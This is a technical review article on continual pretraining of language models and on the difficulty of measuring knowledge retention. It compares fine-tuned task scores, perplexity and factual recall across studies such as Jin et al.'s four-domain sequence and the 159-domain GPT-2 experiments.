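# Continual pretraining and downstream-task evaluation: why knowledge retention is hard to identify in domain-adapted language models

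## Continual pretraining and what it means to retain knowledge

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large, mixed collection of writing to produce a base model, which is the starting point for many uses. Continual pretraining trains an existing model further on new raw text, often one specialised corpus after another, such as biomedical papers, then computer science papers, then physics papers. This takes far less compute than pretraining a new model, but training on the physics papers may damage what the model learned from the biomedical ones.

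It is hard to establish whether a language model has retained its earlier knowledge after continual pretraining. Nobody can list the facts in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so researchers infer what it retained from how it performs on tests. The tests often disagree, partly because they measure different things that are all called retention.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

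Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token pretraining the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "Insulin lowers blood", for example, training pushes up the probability of "sugar". For a text of N tokens, training minimises the loss

−[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)],

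which grows with every token to which the model gave a low probability. The method in *BERT* (2018) is different. It hides some of the tokens, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides, as in "Insulin ___ blood sugar". This is masked-word pretraining, and its model is the cloze test, a sentence with a gap. The GPT and Llama families learn by next-token prediction, BERT and its relatives by masking, as Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in their survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*.

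Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on text that the model has not trained on. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average loss, in natural logarithms, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes continual pretraining as updating a pretrained model with new unlabelled corpora, often from a different domain, while trying to keep its broad competence. When the new text comes from one specialised field, this is usually called domain-adaptive pretraining. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives the examples of Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, general models that their developers adapted to code and mathematics in this way. In older work on continual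 learning, a model learned a series of labelled tasks. Continual pretraining replaces those tasks with a stream of text, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Learning in Transition*. A corpus of physics papers, for example, doesn't include a test of what a model learned or retained, so researchers have to supply one.

One way to test a model is to fine-tune it first, that is, to train it on labelled examples of the task (say, a few thousand sentences, each marked with the relation between the chemical and the protein it mentions), and then score it on new examples. The other way is to prompt it without changing its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the vocabulary for this kind of testing. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, such as to translate "cheese" into French. A few-shot prompt puts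 some solved cases before the question. One that *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces from the GPT-3 paper begins with "sea otter" and its French translation, "loutre de mer". The choice of prompt can affect the score. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The weights were identical in all three cases, so the roughly seven-point gain cannot reflect any difference in what the model had stored.

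When a model's accuracy on a set of biomedical questions falls from 80% to 45% after further training on physics, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to the effect in 1989, in work on neural networks as models of human memory. The term describes a fall in performance. The claim that the knowledge is gone, which the term can seem to imply, needs separate evidence.

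### How task scores became the usual evidence

The practice of adapting a model to a domain and then reporting task scores goes back largely to *Don't Stop Pretraining*, by Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020). They started from RoBERTa, a model already trained to predict masked words in more than 160 gigabytes of English text. They continued pretraining four separate copies, one each on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They trained the biomedical copy on a single pass through 2.68 million papers, about 7.5 billion tokens. Then they fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks from its field.

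Most scores rose after adaptation. On ChemProt, where the model picks which of 13 relations holds between a chemical and a protein, the score went from 81.9 to 84.2. On ACL-ARC, which asks why one computer science paper cites another, it went from 63.0 to 75.4, though the test set has only 139 items and the baseline varied by almost six points between runs. The score on AGNews, a news topic task, stayed at 93.9. As a control, the team also fine-tuned a model adapted to an unrelated field on each task. The model adapted to reviews scored 79.4 on ChemProt, below plain RoBERTa, so extra training on just any text does not explain the gain.

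These results concern learning a new domain. Gururangan and colleagues did not study retention and never trained one model through several domains in sequence, but an appendix lists each copy's loss on every kind of text. In the copy with the better ChemProt score, biomedical training lowered the loss on biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on general text, similar to RoBERTa's original training data, from 1.19 to 1.63.

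The control runs also bear on retention. The team tested the computer science copy of RoBERTa on two news tasks, and news was close to RoBERTa's original training text. That copy's loss on news had risen from 1.08 to 1.92, a large deterioration. After fine-tuning, it still scored 93.5 on AGNews, against 93.9 for the untouched model. On HyperPartisan, where the model judges whether an article is strongly partisan, the score fell from 86.6 to 76.4, though the test set has only 65 articles. The loss and the HyperPartisan score suggest that training on computer science papers seriously damaged the model's grasp of news, while the AGNews score suggests it didn't. Fine-tuning may have repaired the damage for AGNews, which supplies 115,000 labelled examples for it, but not for HyperPartisan, which supplies 515, though two tasks are too few to confirm this explanation.

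### The score table

When a model is trained on several domains in turn, most researchers test it on every domain after each stage and record the scores in a table, a format that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Each row is a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, and each column is a domain. The invented example below shows scores in per cent and includes an extra row for the base model.

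| Checkpoint | Biomedicine | Computer science | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| After biomedicine | 72 | 56 | 51 |
| After computer science | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| After physics | 66 | 68 | 67 |

Write R with subscripts i and j for the score on domain j after training stage i, and T for the number of stages. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer as the average, over all domains except the last, of the final score minus the score just after the model trained on that domain:

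BWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), for i from 1 to T − 1.

The biomedicine score fell from 72 to 66 and the computer science score from 70 to 68, so backward transfer is (−6 − 2)/2 = −4 points. A large negative value is called forgetting.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this ignores everything between the two endpoints. Their measure of forgetting takes the best score at any earlier stage and subtracts the current one. Biomedicine peaked at 75, after the computer science papers, so its forgetting is 9 points. For computer science the figure is 2, and the average is 5.5. The three points that biomedicine gained from computer science are positive backward transfer, and the first formula misses them. (Conventions vary, so it pays to check which one a paper uses. Shi and colleagues treat backward transfer simply as forgetting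 with the sign reversed.)

The final biomedicine score is 66, 6 points above the score in the base row. Someone describing this one run could therefore truthfully report a loss of 9 points, a loss of 6 or a gain of 6.

Researchers can address that problem by reporting the whole table, but deciding what to measure in each cell is harder. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained image classifiers on labelled pictures, such as handwritten digits, and tested them on more pictures of the same kind. A model in continual pretraining trains on raw papers, but its test may be a classification task after fine-tuning, a zero-shot question, or the perplexity of unseen papers, and each choice fills the table with different numbers. Chaudhry and colleagues noted that researchers define a network's knowledge either by its input-output behaviour or by its parameters; the table records only behaviour.

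### Stored, accessible and used

Suppose a single biomedical paper states, "The drug dravitol blocks the enzyme kelvase," a fact invented for this example. A model trains on that paper and then on physics.

The fact is *stored* if the weights encode it in a way that lets the model produce it under some conditions. A lenient test is to give the model the paper's text up to "dravitol blocks the enzyme" and check whether it continues with "kelvase". The fact is *accessible* to a prompt if that prompt elicits it. "Which enzyme does dravitol block?" may work where "Enzyme blocked by dravitol:" fails, so accessibility is always relative to a prompt. The model *uses* the fact when it draws on it in a task that does not ask for it directly. Suppose the model has also learned that kelvase turns the painkiller morvane into its active form, and a doctor asks whether a patient on morvane can start dravitol.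 The model needs both facts to work out the right answer, which is that dravitol would stop the painkiller from working.

A model can memorise a text yet fail almost entirely to answer questions about it. In a classic demonstration, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text, but after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, their accuracy on questions about the other half stayed near zero. Rewriting the biographies in several ways before pretraining largely solved this problem.

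Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, designed an experiment to rule out the possibility that those models had merely learned the facts weakly. They first trained two copies of a small model on the same set of facts, which one copy saw only as statements and the other saw in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then received identical training on new facts about invented countries, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Afterwards, both completed the training sentence almost perfectly (0.995 and 0.997). Given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen, the statement-only copy scored 0.000 and the five-form copy 0.977. Four times as much training on the new facts did not raise the statement-only copy's score. When the researchers replaced one of that copy's internal states, the one just before the answer, with the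 state that the training sentence produces, its score rose to 0.963, so the model had stored the facts but the prompt had not retrieved them.

Widely used large models also store facts that they fail to recall directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model gives it in more than half of its gradable answers to at least one of two prompts that contain the original passage. They count it as known only if the model passes the same threshold on each of four plain questions, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. Letting the models reason before answering cut the failures to 11 or 12%. Some of the gap arises because storage requires passing on only one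 prompt while knowledge requires passing on all four questions, but the gap is too large for the definitions to explain all of it.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording a question; the failures they observed clustered on rare facts and reversed questions. Jang and colleagues' results, however, depended almost entirely on wording. The most likely explanation for the difference is that commercial models have been trained on questions in every form, as the five-form copy was on a small scale. A base model that has just been trained on physics papers may handle rewording less well.

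Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has stored a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal states, rather than relying on prompts. Across three open models, the classifier ranked answers better than the models' own output probabilities did, by 40% on average, with a range of 14% to 57%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A test that asked the model to complete the original sentence would presumably have missed some of those facts.

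*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from real biomedicine that a model can access a fact without being able to use it. The researchers fine-tuned models on facts such as which drug targets a certain protein, after checking that the models had almost no prior knowledge of them. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters then recalled 99.6% of the facts when asked directly, but got only 12.4% on questions that chained two facts together, like the one about dravitol and morvane. Copying the model's internal representation of the key term from one layer to another raised this to 50.4%. That is an upper limit, because the researchers picked whichever layers worked best, but the copying added no new information. Allen-Zhu and Li's companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), had found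 the same gap between recall and use with simpler questions. Models that could state a number about a person were poor at classifying it as odd or even unless they wrote out the steps.

Suppose that, after training on the physics papers, the model still finishes the old sentence about dravitol but fails the plain question. It has retained the fact in the sense of storage but not access. If a tester then fine-tunes it on other biomedical questions, it may answer correctly again, in which case the score table will show no loss. A correct answer can also mislead, because a model with no trace of dravitol in its weights might tell the doctor "no" simply because caution about mixing drugs is likely to be right.

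### Four views of retention

Some researchers measure retention by testing whether the model can still do its earlier tasks, usually after some fine-tuning, as Jin and colleagues did with a stream of research papers. Others use loss to measure whether the model still predicts text from the earlier domain as well, or test which individual facts it can still produce. A fourth group counts knowledge as lost only if better prompts, brief retraining or changes inside the model fail to recover it. Under this definition, a drop that these methods can reverse is spurious forgetting.

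## The case for judging retention by downstream tasks

Developers adapt a language model to a field because they want to use it there. A group that trains a model on biomedical papers may want it to find drug-protein interactions reported in new papers. If the model later trains on physics and still does this as well as before, the group has lost nothing it cared about. On this view, a model retains its knowledge of a field if it is still a good starting point for that field's tasks.

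Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Lifelong Pretraining*, turned this argument into an experiment that others later copied. They wanted "a single model applicable to all domains", and they defined catastrophic forgetting as a significant drop in how useful the model is for fine-tuning on a task from an earlier domain. They also trained models on tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020. They set retention aside there because few people need a model that performs well on outdated tweets, a reason that makes sense only if retention matters because it is useful.

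The same argument is a reason to distrust loss as a measure. Loss is computed over every word of a text, including stock phrases that no application depends on, so it can rise without any user noticing. Jin and colleagues criticized earlier work on models that train on successive years of text for evaluating only language modelling, not performance after fine-tuning.

### Four research fields in sequence

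The team trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, on the full text of papers in biomedicine, then computer science, then materials science, then physics. Training lasted 8,000 steps for the first field and 4,000 for each later one, which was less than one pass through any of the collections. In the basic condition, sequential pretraining, the team never reused papers from an earlier field. Developers can face the same restriction because of privacy rules or a limited budget.

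They saved a checkpoint after pretraining on each field and chose two labelled datasets per field for testing. For biomedicine, these were ChemProt, a chemical-protein task, and RCT, where the task is to classify each sentence in a medical abstract by its role. For each dataset from a field the checkpoint had already seen, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the checkpoint and scored it. All checkpoints were fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, so any reliable difference in score must come from the checkpoints themselves.

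They compared the results with those of RoBERTa without further training, a separate model for each field, and one model trained on all four fields shuffled together.

### How much of the biomedical gain survived

The table below gives the biomedical results for the untouched model, the model trained only on biomedicine (the first domain in the sequence), and the model at the end of the sequence. Log perplexity is the average loss on hidden words, so lower is better.

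| Model | ChemProt | RCT | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched RoBERTa | 82.03 ± 0.7 | 78.07 ± 0.7 | 1.993 |
| Biomedicine only | 83.74 ± 0.3 | 81.10 ± 0.5 | 1.210 |
| All four fields in sequence | 82.09 ± 0.5 | 79.60 ± 0.5 | 1.654 |
| Share of the gain that survived | 4% | 50% | 43% |

The last row gives the fraction of the improvement from biomedical training that remained at the end. For ChemProt this is (82.09 − 82.03)/(83.74 − 82.03), or 0.06/1.71. Taken at face value, these fractions mean that the model lost nearly everything useful for ChemProt and half of what was useful for RCT.

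The spreads are too large for such a precise reading. If they are standard deviations between runs, the 0.06 points left on ChemProt have an uncertainty of about 0.9. The surviving share could then be anywhere from about −50% to +50%, and for RCT from about 20% to 80%. Averaging several runs narrows these ranges somewhat, but the spreads probably leave out any variation between pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute to repeat. The falls of 1.65 and 1.50 points from the biomedicine-only scores are probably real, but the difference between the surviving shares of 4% and 50% may well be noise.

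A second experiment supports this doubt. When Jin and colleagues repeated the sequence with the larger RoBERTa model, it kept about 65% of the gain on ChemProt and 27% on RCT, reversing which task retained more of its gain.

The computer science results look better. On ACL-ARC, the citation task, the model trained on all four fields in turn scored 72.73, against 72.20 for a model trained on computer science alone and 64.32 for RoBERTa with no further pretraining. On SciERC, which asks for relations between scientific terms, the scores were 81.43, 81.24 and 79.07 in the same order. Judged by these tasks, training on the two later fields did no visible harm, although the model's loss on computer science papers was still higher than the specialised model's, at 1.807 against 1.629.

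The tweets give a cleaner measurement, even though the team did not treat them as a test of retention. An appendix lists scores on two tasks built from 2014 tweets: predicting the hashtag and predicting the emoji. Training on 2014 tweets raised the hashtag score from 56.65 to 61.62, and after three more years of tweets it was 59.00, so 47% of the gain survived. The emoji score rose from 28.73 to 33.37 and then fell to 32.69, so 85% of the gain survived. Two tasks built from the same year's tweets therefore led to very different estimates of how much the model had kept. The spreads are between 0.1 and 0.6 points on gains of almost five, too small to explain the difference. Later tweets may have hurt the hashtag score more because hashtags often name the events of a particular year, while emojis mostly follow tone.

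### Replay and distillation

Jin and colleagues then tried several methods for limiting the damage. For replay, they stored 100,000 earlier examples and trained on a batch of them every ten steps. This gave small gains over plain sequential training on ChemProt (to 82.73) and RCT (to 79.98), but barely helped elsewhere. The loss on biomedical papers rose slightly, from 1.654 to 1.737, and the team suspected that the model was overfitting to the stored examples.

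Distillation worked better. The team used its simplest form, logit distillation, which kept the checkpoint from the previous field and penalised the new model when its predicted probabilities moved away from the old model's. This gave 83.39 on ChemProt, 81.21 on RCT and a log perplexity of 1.392. The model kept about 80% of the original gain on ChemProt, all of it on RCT and 77% of it in log perplexity. On the tasks from the first two fields, it scored higher than the model trained on all four fields together, though mostly by margins within the spreads.

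Distillation led to a higher loss on the final field, physics, than plain sequential training (1.460 against 1.381), and one of the two physics scores fell by almost three points, possibly because the penalty makes it harder for the model to learn anything new. It also took about 65% more passes through the network. When the team applied it less often to save compute, the scores on ChemProt and RCT were 82.80 and 79.80, about the same as with replay.

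Enlarging the replay store from 100,000 examples to 10 million cut the biomedical log perplexity from 1.737 to 1.438, which preserved 71% of the original improvement in loss. The task scores hardly changed, at 82.87 and 79.98, and Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that replay may not be an effective method for continual pretraining. A researcher who looked only at loss would have concluded that replay with a large store works nearly as well as distillation.

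Those who judge retention by usefulness can reasonably reply that the lower loss did not help anyone working on these two tasks. But biomedical training had raised the ChemProt score by only 1.7 points, with spreads of 0.3 to 0.7, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected.

### Two later versions of the experiment

In *ELLE*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the fine-tuned task scores and also measured forgetting by applying the backward-transfer formula to perplexity. Higher perplexity is worse, so a positive value means forgetting. They trained a small BERT-style model on five kinds of text in turn: Wikipedia and books, news, Amazon reviews, biomedical papers and computer science papers. Each kind had roughly 3.4 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on one task per domain.

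Their own method, ELLE, enlarges the network from 30 million to 125 million parameters during training, replays some old text, and attaches a learned marker to each domain's text. The last column of the table below is calculated by applying the backward-transfer formula to their task scores for each stage.

| Method | Final average task score | Average rise in perplexity | Backward transfer on tasks |
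|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 70.5 | 9.81 | −3.6 |
| Replay | 70.7 | 3.16 | −2.7 |
| Logit distillation | 69.2 | 1.92 | −0.4 |
| ELLE | 77.8 | 0.44 | +2.0 |

Replay cut the rise in perplexity by two thirds, yet the final task average hardly changed. Distillation, the best method in Jin and colleagues' paper stream, came last on final task scores here. It also had almost no forgetting by the backward-transfer formula, because it had learned less to begin with. Just after the news stage, the distilled model scored 69.8 on HyperPartisan, the task of spotting partisan articles, while the plainly trained model scored 80.2. (That test set is very small, so the exact gap means little.)

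ELLE's lead is hard to attribute to better retention. ELLE enlarged its network, while the table's other methods stayed at 30 million parameters, and a larger network is usually a better starting point for fine-tuning whether or not it remembers more. ELLE averaged 76.4 even without the learned markers, so growth and the steps that go with it account for most of the gain. Its score on MNLI, the task for the first domain, rose from 77.1 to 83.2 over the four later stages. That increase is useful to a developer, but it probably reflects the larger network much more than any better memory of Wikipedia.

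In *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, Ke and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to the original design. They trained RoBERTa on six domains in turn (restaurant, phone and camera reviews, and papers on language processing, AI and biomedicine) and fine-tuned the final model on a task from each. Their forgetting rate is backward transfer with the sign reversed. Their method, DAS, shrinks the updates to parts of the network that matter most for earlier knowledge.

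RoBERTa without continual pretraining averaged 73.64 on the six tasks. Plain sequential training reached 76.36 with a forgetting rate of 1.14, and DAS reached 77.93 with a rate of −1.09, meaning earlier tasks improved on balance. These averages vary by about a point between runs, so a 1.6-point lead in one comparison would be weak evidence. But DAS also scored higher in all five domain orders the team tried, by 0.4 to 2.0 points, which makes a real advantage likely.

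The plain sequential result is perhaps the best support for the usefulness view. A single model trained on all six domains in turn, with no protection against forgetting, averaged 76.36, almost the same as the 76.40 averaged by six separate models, each adapted to one domain. A developer choosing between one model and six would care much more about those averages than about a forgetting rate of 1.14.

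A model can also have a low forgetting rate and still perform poorly. Ke and colleagues tested HAT, a method that assigns each domain its own part of the network. Its forgetting rate was −0.13, but its average score was 66.80, well below RoBERTa's score without further training.

Their biomedical task was again ChemProt. Adapting a model to biomedicine alone raised the score from 72.38 to 72.84, a gain smaller than the unadapted model's 0.7-point spread. DAS scored 72.80. Because biomedical training barely changed the ChemProt score, that score can't show whether DAS preserved biomedical knowledge.

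### What a task score requires the model to know

With enough runs and large enough test sets, this kind of experiment can establish which checkpoint is the better starting point for a given task and number of labelled examples. Jin and colleagues found that continual pretraining generally helped more when they fine-tuned on fewer examples, so a loss that would go unnoticed with thousands of labels could matter with fifty.

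Researchers have also read the same scores as evidence about knowledge. Jin and colleagues wrote in their abstract that distillation was best at "retaining downstream performance in earlier domains", and the survey *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats that wording. In their introduction, however, Jin and colleagues called distillation the most effective approach for "knowledge retention". They define knowledge retention as performance on tasks from the domains a model has seen, so in their paper the two phrases mean the same thing. If "knowledge" is read in its ordinary sense, however, the claim in the introduction is much stronger.

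A model can score well on ChemProt without having retained the relevant facts. Each item is a passage that mentions a chemical and a protein, and the model picks the relation that the passage expresses. Suppose the passage reads "dravitol blocks kelvase", the invented fact from the earlier example. A model that has retained nothing about dravitol can still choose "inhibitor", because the passage states the relation. The task requires knowledge of how biomedical authors describe inhibition, which is real knowledge of the field, but it doesn't require memory of what any particular drug does. RCT requires even less knowledge, since wording and position often reveal whether a sentence reports a method or a result.

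A model can therefore keep a steady ChemProt score while losing many biomedical facts. Fine-tuning may also restore some of what later training disrupted, which makes the score harder to interpret. A falling score could mean that the model lost knowledge, or that its weights moved to a place from which the same fine-tuning recipe works less well. These ambiguities don't matter to someone who only wants a good classifier.

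### The protocol in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this protocol, mostly for models that developers expect to fine-tune. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a masked-word model in two sizes on a mixture of biomedical papers and clinical notes, and then on clinical notes alone. To test whether it had kept its biomedical knowledge, they took the checkpoints from before and after the second phase and fine-tuned both on ChemProt. The smaller model's score went from 90.2 to 89.9 and the larger one's from 90.5 to 90.8. They concluded that the model had "retained substantial biomedical knowledge".

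Without this extra training, ModernBERT scored 89.5 in the smaller size and 90.2 in the larger. The first phase, which included about 50 billion tokens of biomedical text, had therefore raised the scores by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. The test can detect serious damage, since one older clinical model scored 74.2 on it, and the results show that clinical training caused no such damage. But they are very weak evidence of how much the model kept from those 50 billion tokens.

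Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LOIRE*, followed ELLE's approach and used the same five kinds of text. They report that their method matches or beats earlier methods on task performance, with 29% less compute on average. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) compares ways of arranging training text by perplexity and fine-tuned scores on eight tasks, though it studies how well models learn a new domain. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) still treats retention as continued performance on earlier domains, and measures forgetting by the largest drop in accuracy over the sequence.

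Other recent work has moved away from task scores. One likely reason is that people now prompt most large models directly, so fewer of them care how well a model works as a starting point for fine-tuning. Sounack and colleagues note that research has shifted towards models that generate text, although they argue that masked-word models are still better for tasks such as classification. *GAIN* (2026) adapts a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to eight domains in turn and reports forgetting as the percentage change in perplexity on each earlier domain. *TFGN* (2026) also uses perplexity, from which it computes backward transfer, and adds a few writing prompts to catch failures that perplexity misses.

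## The case for judging retention by language-modelling loss

Many researchers prefer to measure retention by language-modelling loss, which reflects how well a model still predicts text from an earlier domain. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on four research fields in sequence, its loss on biomedical papers showed partial forgetting more clearly than its noisy ChemProt scores did.

Training minimises the loss on the new corpus, so the loss on the old one evaluates what the model learned before by the same measure. The researcher needs only held-out papers, with no labels, no fine-tuning and no prompts whose wording might affect the result. Every token in those papers is a test item, so the sample is far larger than a small task set such as HyperPartisan. Loss also responds to small changes. If the probability of the right word falls from 60% to 40%, the loss on that word rises from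 0.51 to 0.92, but a multiple-choice score stays the same unless a wrong answer overtakes the right one.

The average loss on a domain's text is the sum of the text's own unpredictability, which even a perfect model would face, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Later training can't change the text's unpredictability, so any rise in average loss is an equal rise in the divergence. If the held-out papers are a fair sample of the domain, a higher loss therefore means that the model has become worse at predicting the domain's text, though it doesn't show which predictions got worse.

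Task benchmarks also reflect a judgement about which abilities matter. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out loss to measure how well a model has learned legal or German text, partly to avoid assuming which tasks should benefit. The same reasoning applies to retention, since nobody knows which parts of biomedicine a later user will need.

### A sequence of 159 domains

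In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to track models through a far longer sequence of domains than Jin and colleagues' four fields. Their corpus has 6.6 billion tokens from Wikipedia and scientific papers, divided into 159 narrow domains such as nutrition, agriculture and number theory. They trained four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, and Llama2-7B, making one pass through each domain. After each domain, they saved a checkpoint and computed its perplexity on the current and earlier domains, using test sets of more than a million tokens each.

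The team used two domain orders. One was random, and the other placed similar domains next to each other, starting with Wikipedia's culture pages, which are closest to GPT-2's original training text. The team measured forgetting against the best earlier checkpoint, as Chaudhry and colleagues did, but in perplexity. They reported medians because a checkpoint occasionally had an extremely high perplexity on a single domain.

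Every GPT-2 model finished with lower perplexity on the training domains than it had at the start, and random order gave the better final result. Ordering the domains by similarity gave larger improvements on roughly the last 40 domains, but these gains faded as the training text moved further away, and reached their low point when the sequence switched from Wikipedia to scientific papers. In random order, the improvement on old domains did not fade.

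That last result partly reflects relearning. The 159 domains belong to only 18 broad fields, with 39 from computer science and 30 from mathematics, so a model trained on them in random order repeatedly trains on related text. Its perplexity on topology may stay low because it has just trained on number theory. A developer may not care about the difference, but perplexity alone can't separate relearning from retention.

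Smaller models forgot more. In a later blog post, *Domain adapting LLMs*, Yıldız reports average forgetting of 2.21 perplexity points for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.48 for the largest. Some of this difference may come from measuring forgetting in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A rise of 0.1 in loss adds 3.2 points to a perplexity of 30 but only 1.6 to a perplexity of 15, and the smaller models had higher perplexities throughout. If the smallest model's perplexity was about one and a half times the largest model's, the same rise in loss for both would account for the whole gap.

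Further training of Llama2-7B, by contrast, raised its perplexity even on the domain it had just trained on, although its training loss fell normally. Yıldız and colleagues suspect that most of the domains were too small for a model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, since its perplexity very rarely improved on domains below 75 megabytes. They advise caution about its forgetting figures, which cannot measure the loss of something the model never gained.

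### How newlines can outweigh domain terms

In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at this result, in which a model gets worse at predicting the kind of text it is training on. They trained separate copies of OLMo-1B, LLaMA-7B and three sizes of GPT-2, each on a single domain. Training on scientific papers lowered test perplexity on those papers, but training on Wikipedia domains raised it, and the increase tended to be larger for domains that resembled the model's original training text. For some Wikipedia domains, the loss rose even on the first 3% of the training text, which the model had already seen.

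The team showed the 20 most extreme domains for each model, so the effect is probably less common than it appears in their graphs. In the 159-domain study, which has several of the same authors and uses the same corpus, training on a single domain made the largest GPT-2 worse on only six of them.

Öncel and colleagues then sorted OLMo-1B's predictions by token. Predictions of newlines became much worse whatever the training domain, and a few newline tokens accounted for most of the rise in perplexity. *Domain adapting LLMs* also reports worse predictions of punctuation and generic function words. A model trained on high-energy physics got better at predicting "asymptotic" and "projections" and worse at predicting "specifically" and "complete". The worse newline predictions are puzzling because the training text presumably had newlines in much the same places as the test text, and the paper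 offers no explanation.

The invented figures below give the loss of two checkpoints, A and B, on the same biomedical text, and show how common tokens can outweigh the rest.

| Kind of token | Share of the text | Loss at A | Loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines and punctuation | 15% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary words | 83% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Biomedical terms | 2% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average | | 2.348 | 2.398 |
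| Perplexity | | 10.5 | 11.0 |

A loss of 5.0 means the model assigns the right word a probability of 0.7%, and a loss of 3.0 means it assigns 5%. Checkpoint B is about seven times as likely to produce the right biomedical term, but its perplexity is higher because its worse predictions of newlines outweigh that gain. If A is the base model and B is the same model after biomedical training, someone looking only at perplexity would conclude that the training had failed.

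Now suppose training on physics takes the model from B back to A. Perplexity improves from 11.0 to 10.5. A score table would count this as positive backward transfer, though the model has lost everything it gained on biomedical terms.

A single fact affects the average loss even less. If later training raises the loss on "kelvase", in the invented sentence about dravitol, from 0.1 to 10, the model has almost entirely lost the ability to complete the sentence, but the average loss over a million-token test set rises by only about 0.00001.

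### Falling perplexity and unstable recall

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tracked perplexity and factual recall together during training. They chose 50 people and 50 places from Dolma, the open corpus used to train the OLMo models. Half of each group appear in Dolma very often and half less often. For each person or place, they collected the main Wikipedia page and the 99 other pages that mention it most, which left 9,171 documents after they removed duplicates. They then replaced each document with its January 2025 revision, so the models trained on new facts in a familiar style.

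The team used GPT-4o to draft ten questions per entity from its main page, then checked them by hand. The questions covered plain facts, the current state of affairs, what was true at a given time, and links with other people or places. Some were rewordings of other questions. Each response's recall score was the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. An entity counted as acquired when its average score over the ten questions rose to 60%, and as forgotten when it fell back below 60%.

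Three instruction-tuned models, which had already been taught to follow requests, were trained further: OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows results for plain LoRA training over ten passes through the documents.

| Model and measure | Before | 2 passes | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
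| OLMo 7B, perplexity | – | 8.28 | 8.05 | 7.89 | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| OLMo 7B, recall (%) | 41 | 45 | 41 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 8B, perplexity | – | 7.16 | 6.54 | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.56 |
| Llama 8B, recall (%) | 52 | 52 | 48 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 1B, perplexity | – | 11.66 | 11.06 | 10.73 | 10.49 | 10.30 |
| Llama 1B, recall (%) | 30 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that models acquire facts briefly and then overwrite them. OLMo fits that description well, since its recall peaked early and ended six points below its starting level. The larger Llama's recall hardly changed, while the smaller one's rose by ten points and stayed there, although individual entities kept crossing the 60% line in both directions. Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, so it could not be used to predict whether recall would rise, fall or stay about the same.

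Perplexity was also a poor guide to the choice of training method. When the team added a penalty to keep OLMo close to its original predictions, it ended with higher perplexity (9.16 instead of 7.65) but also higher recall (43% instead of 35%). When they put tags around the names in the training text, perplexity after two passes was lower (4.74 instead of 8.28), but so was recall (42% instead of 45%). The tags are presumably easy to predict, which would explain how they lowered perplexity without teaching the model anything more about the people and places.

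To test whether the models just needed more training, the team trained the 1B model for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37 to 38% between the third and fifth passes, then fell to between 20 and 23%, well below its starting level. Perplexity fell quickly and then levelled off.

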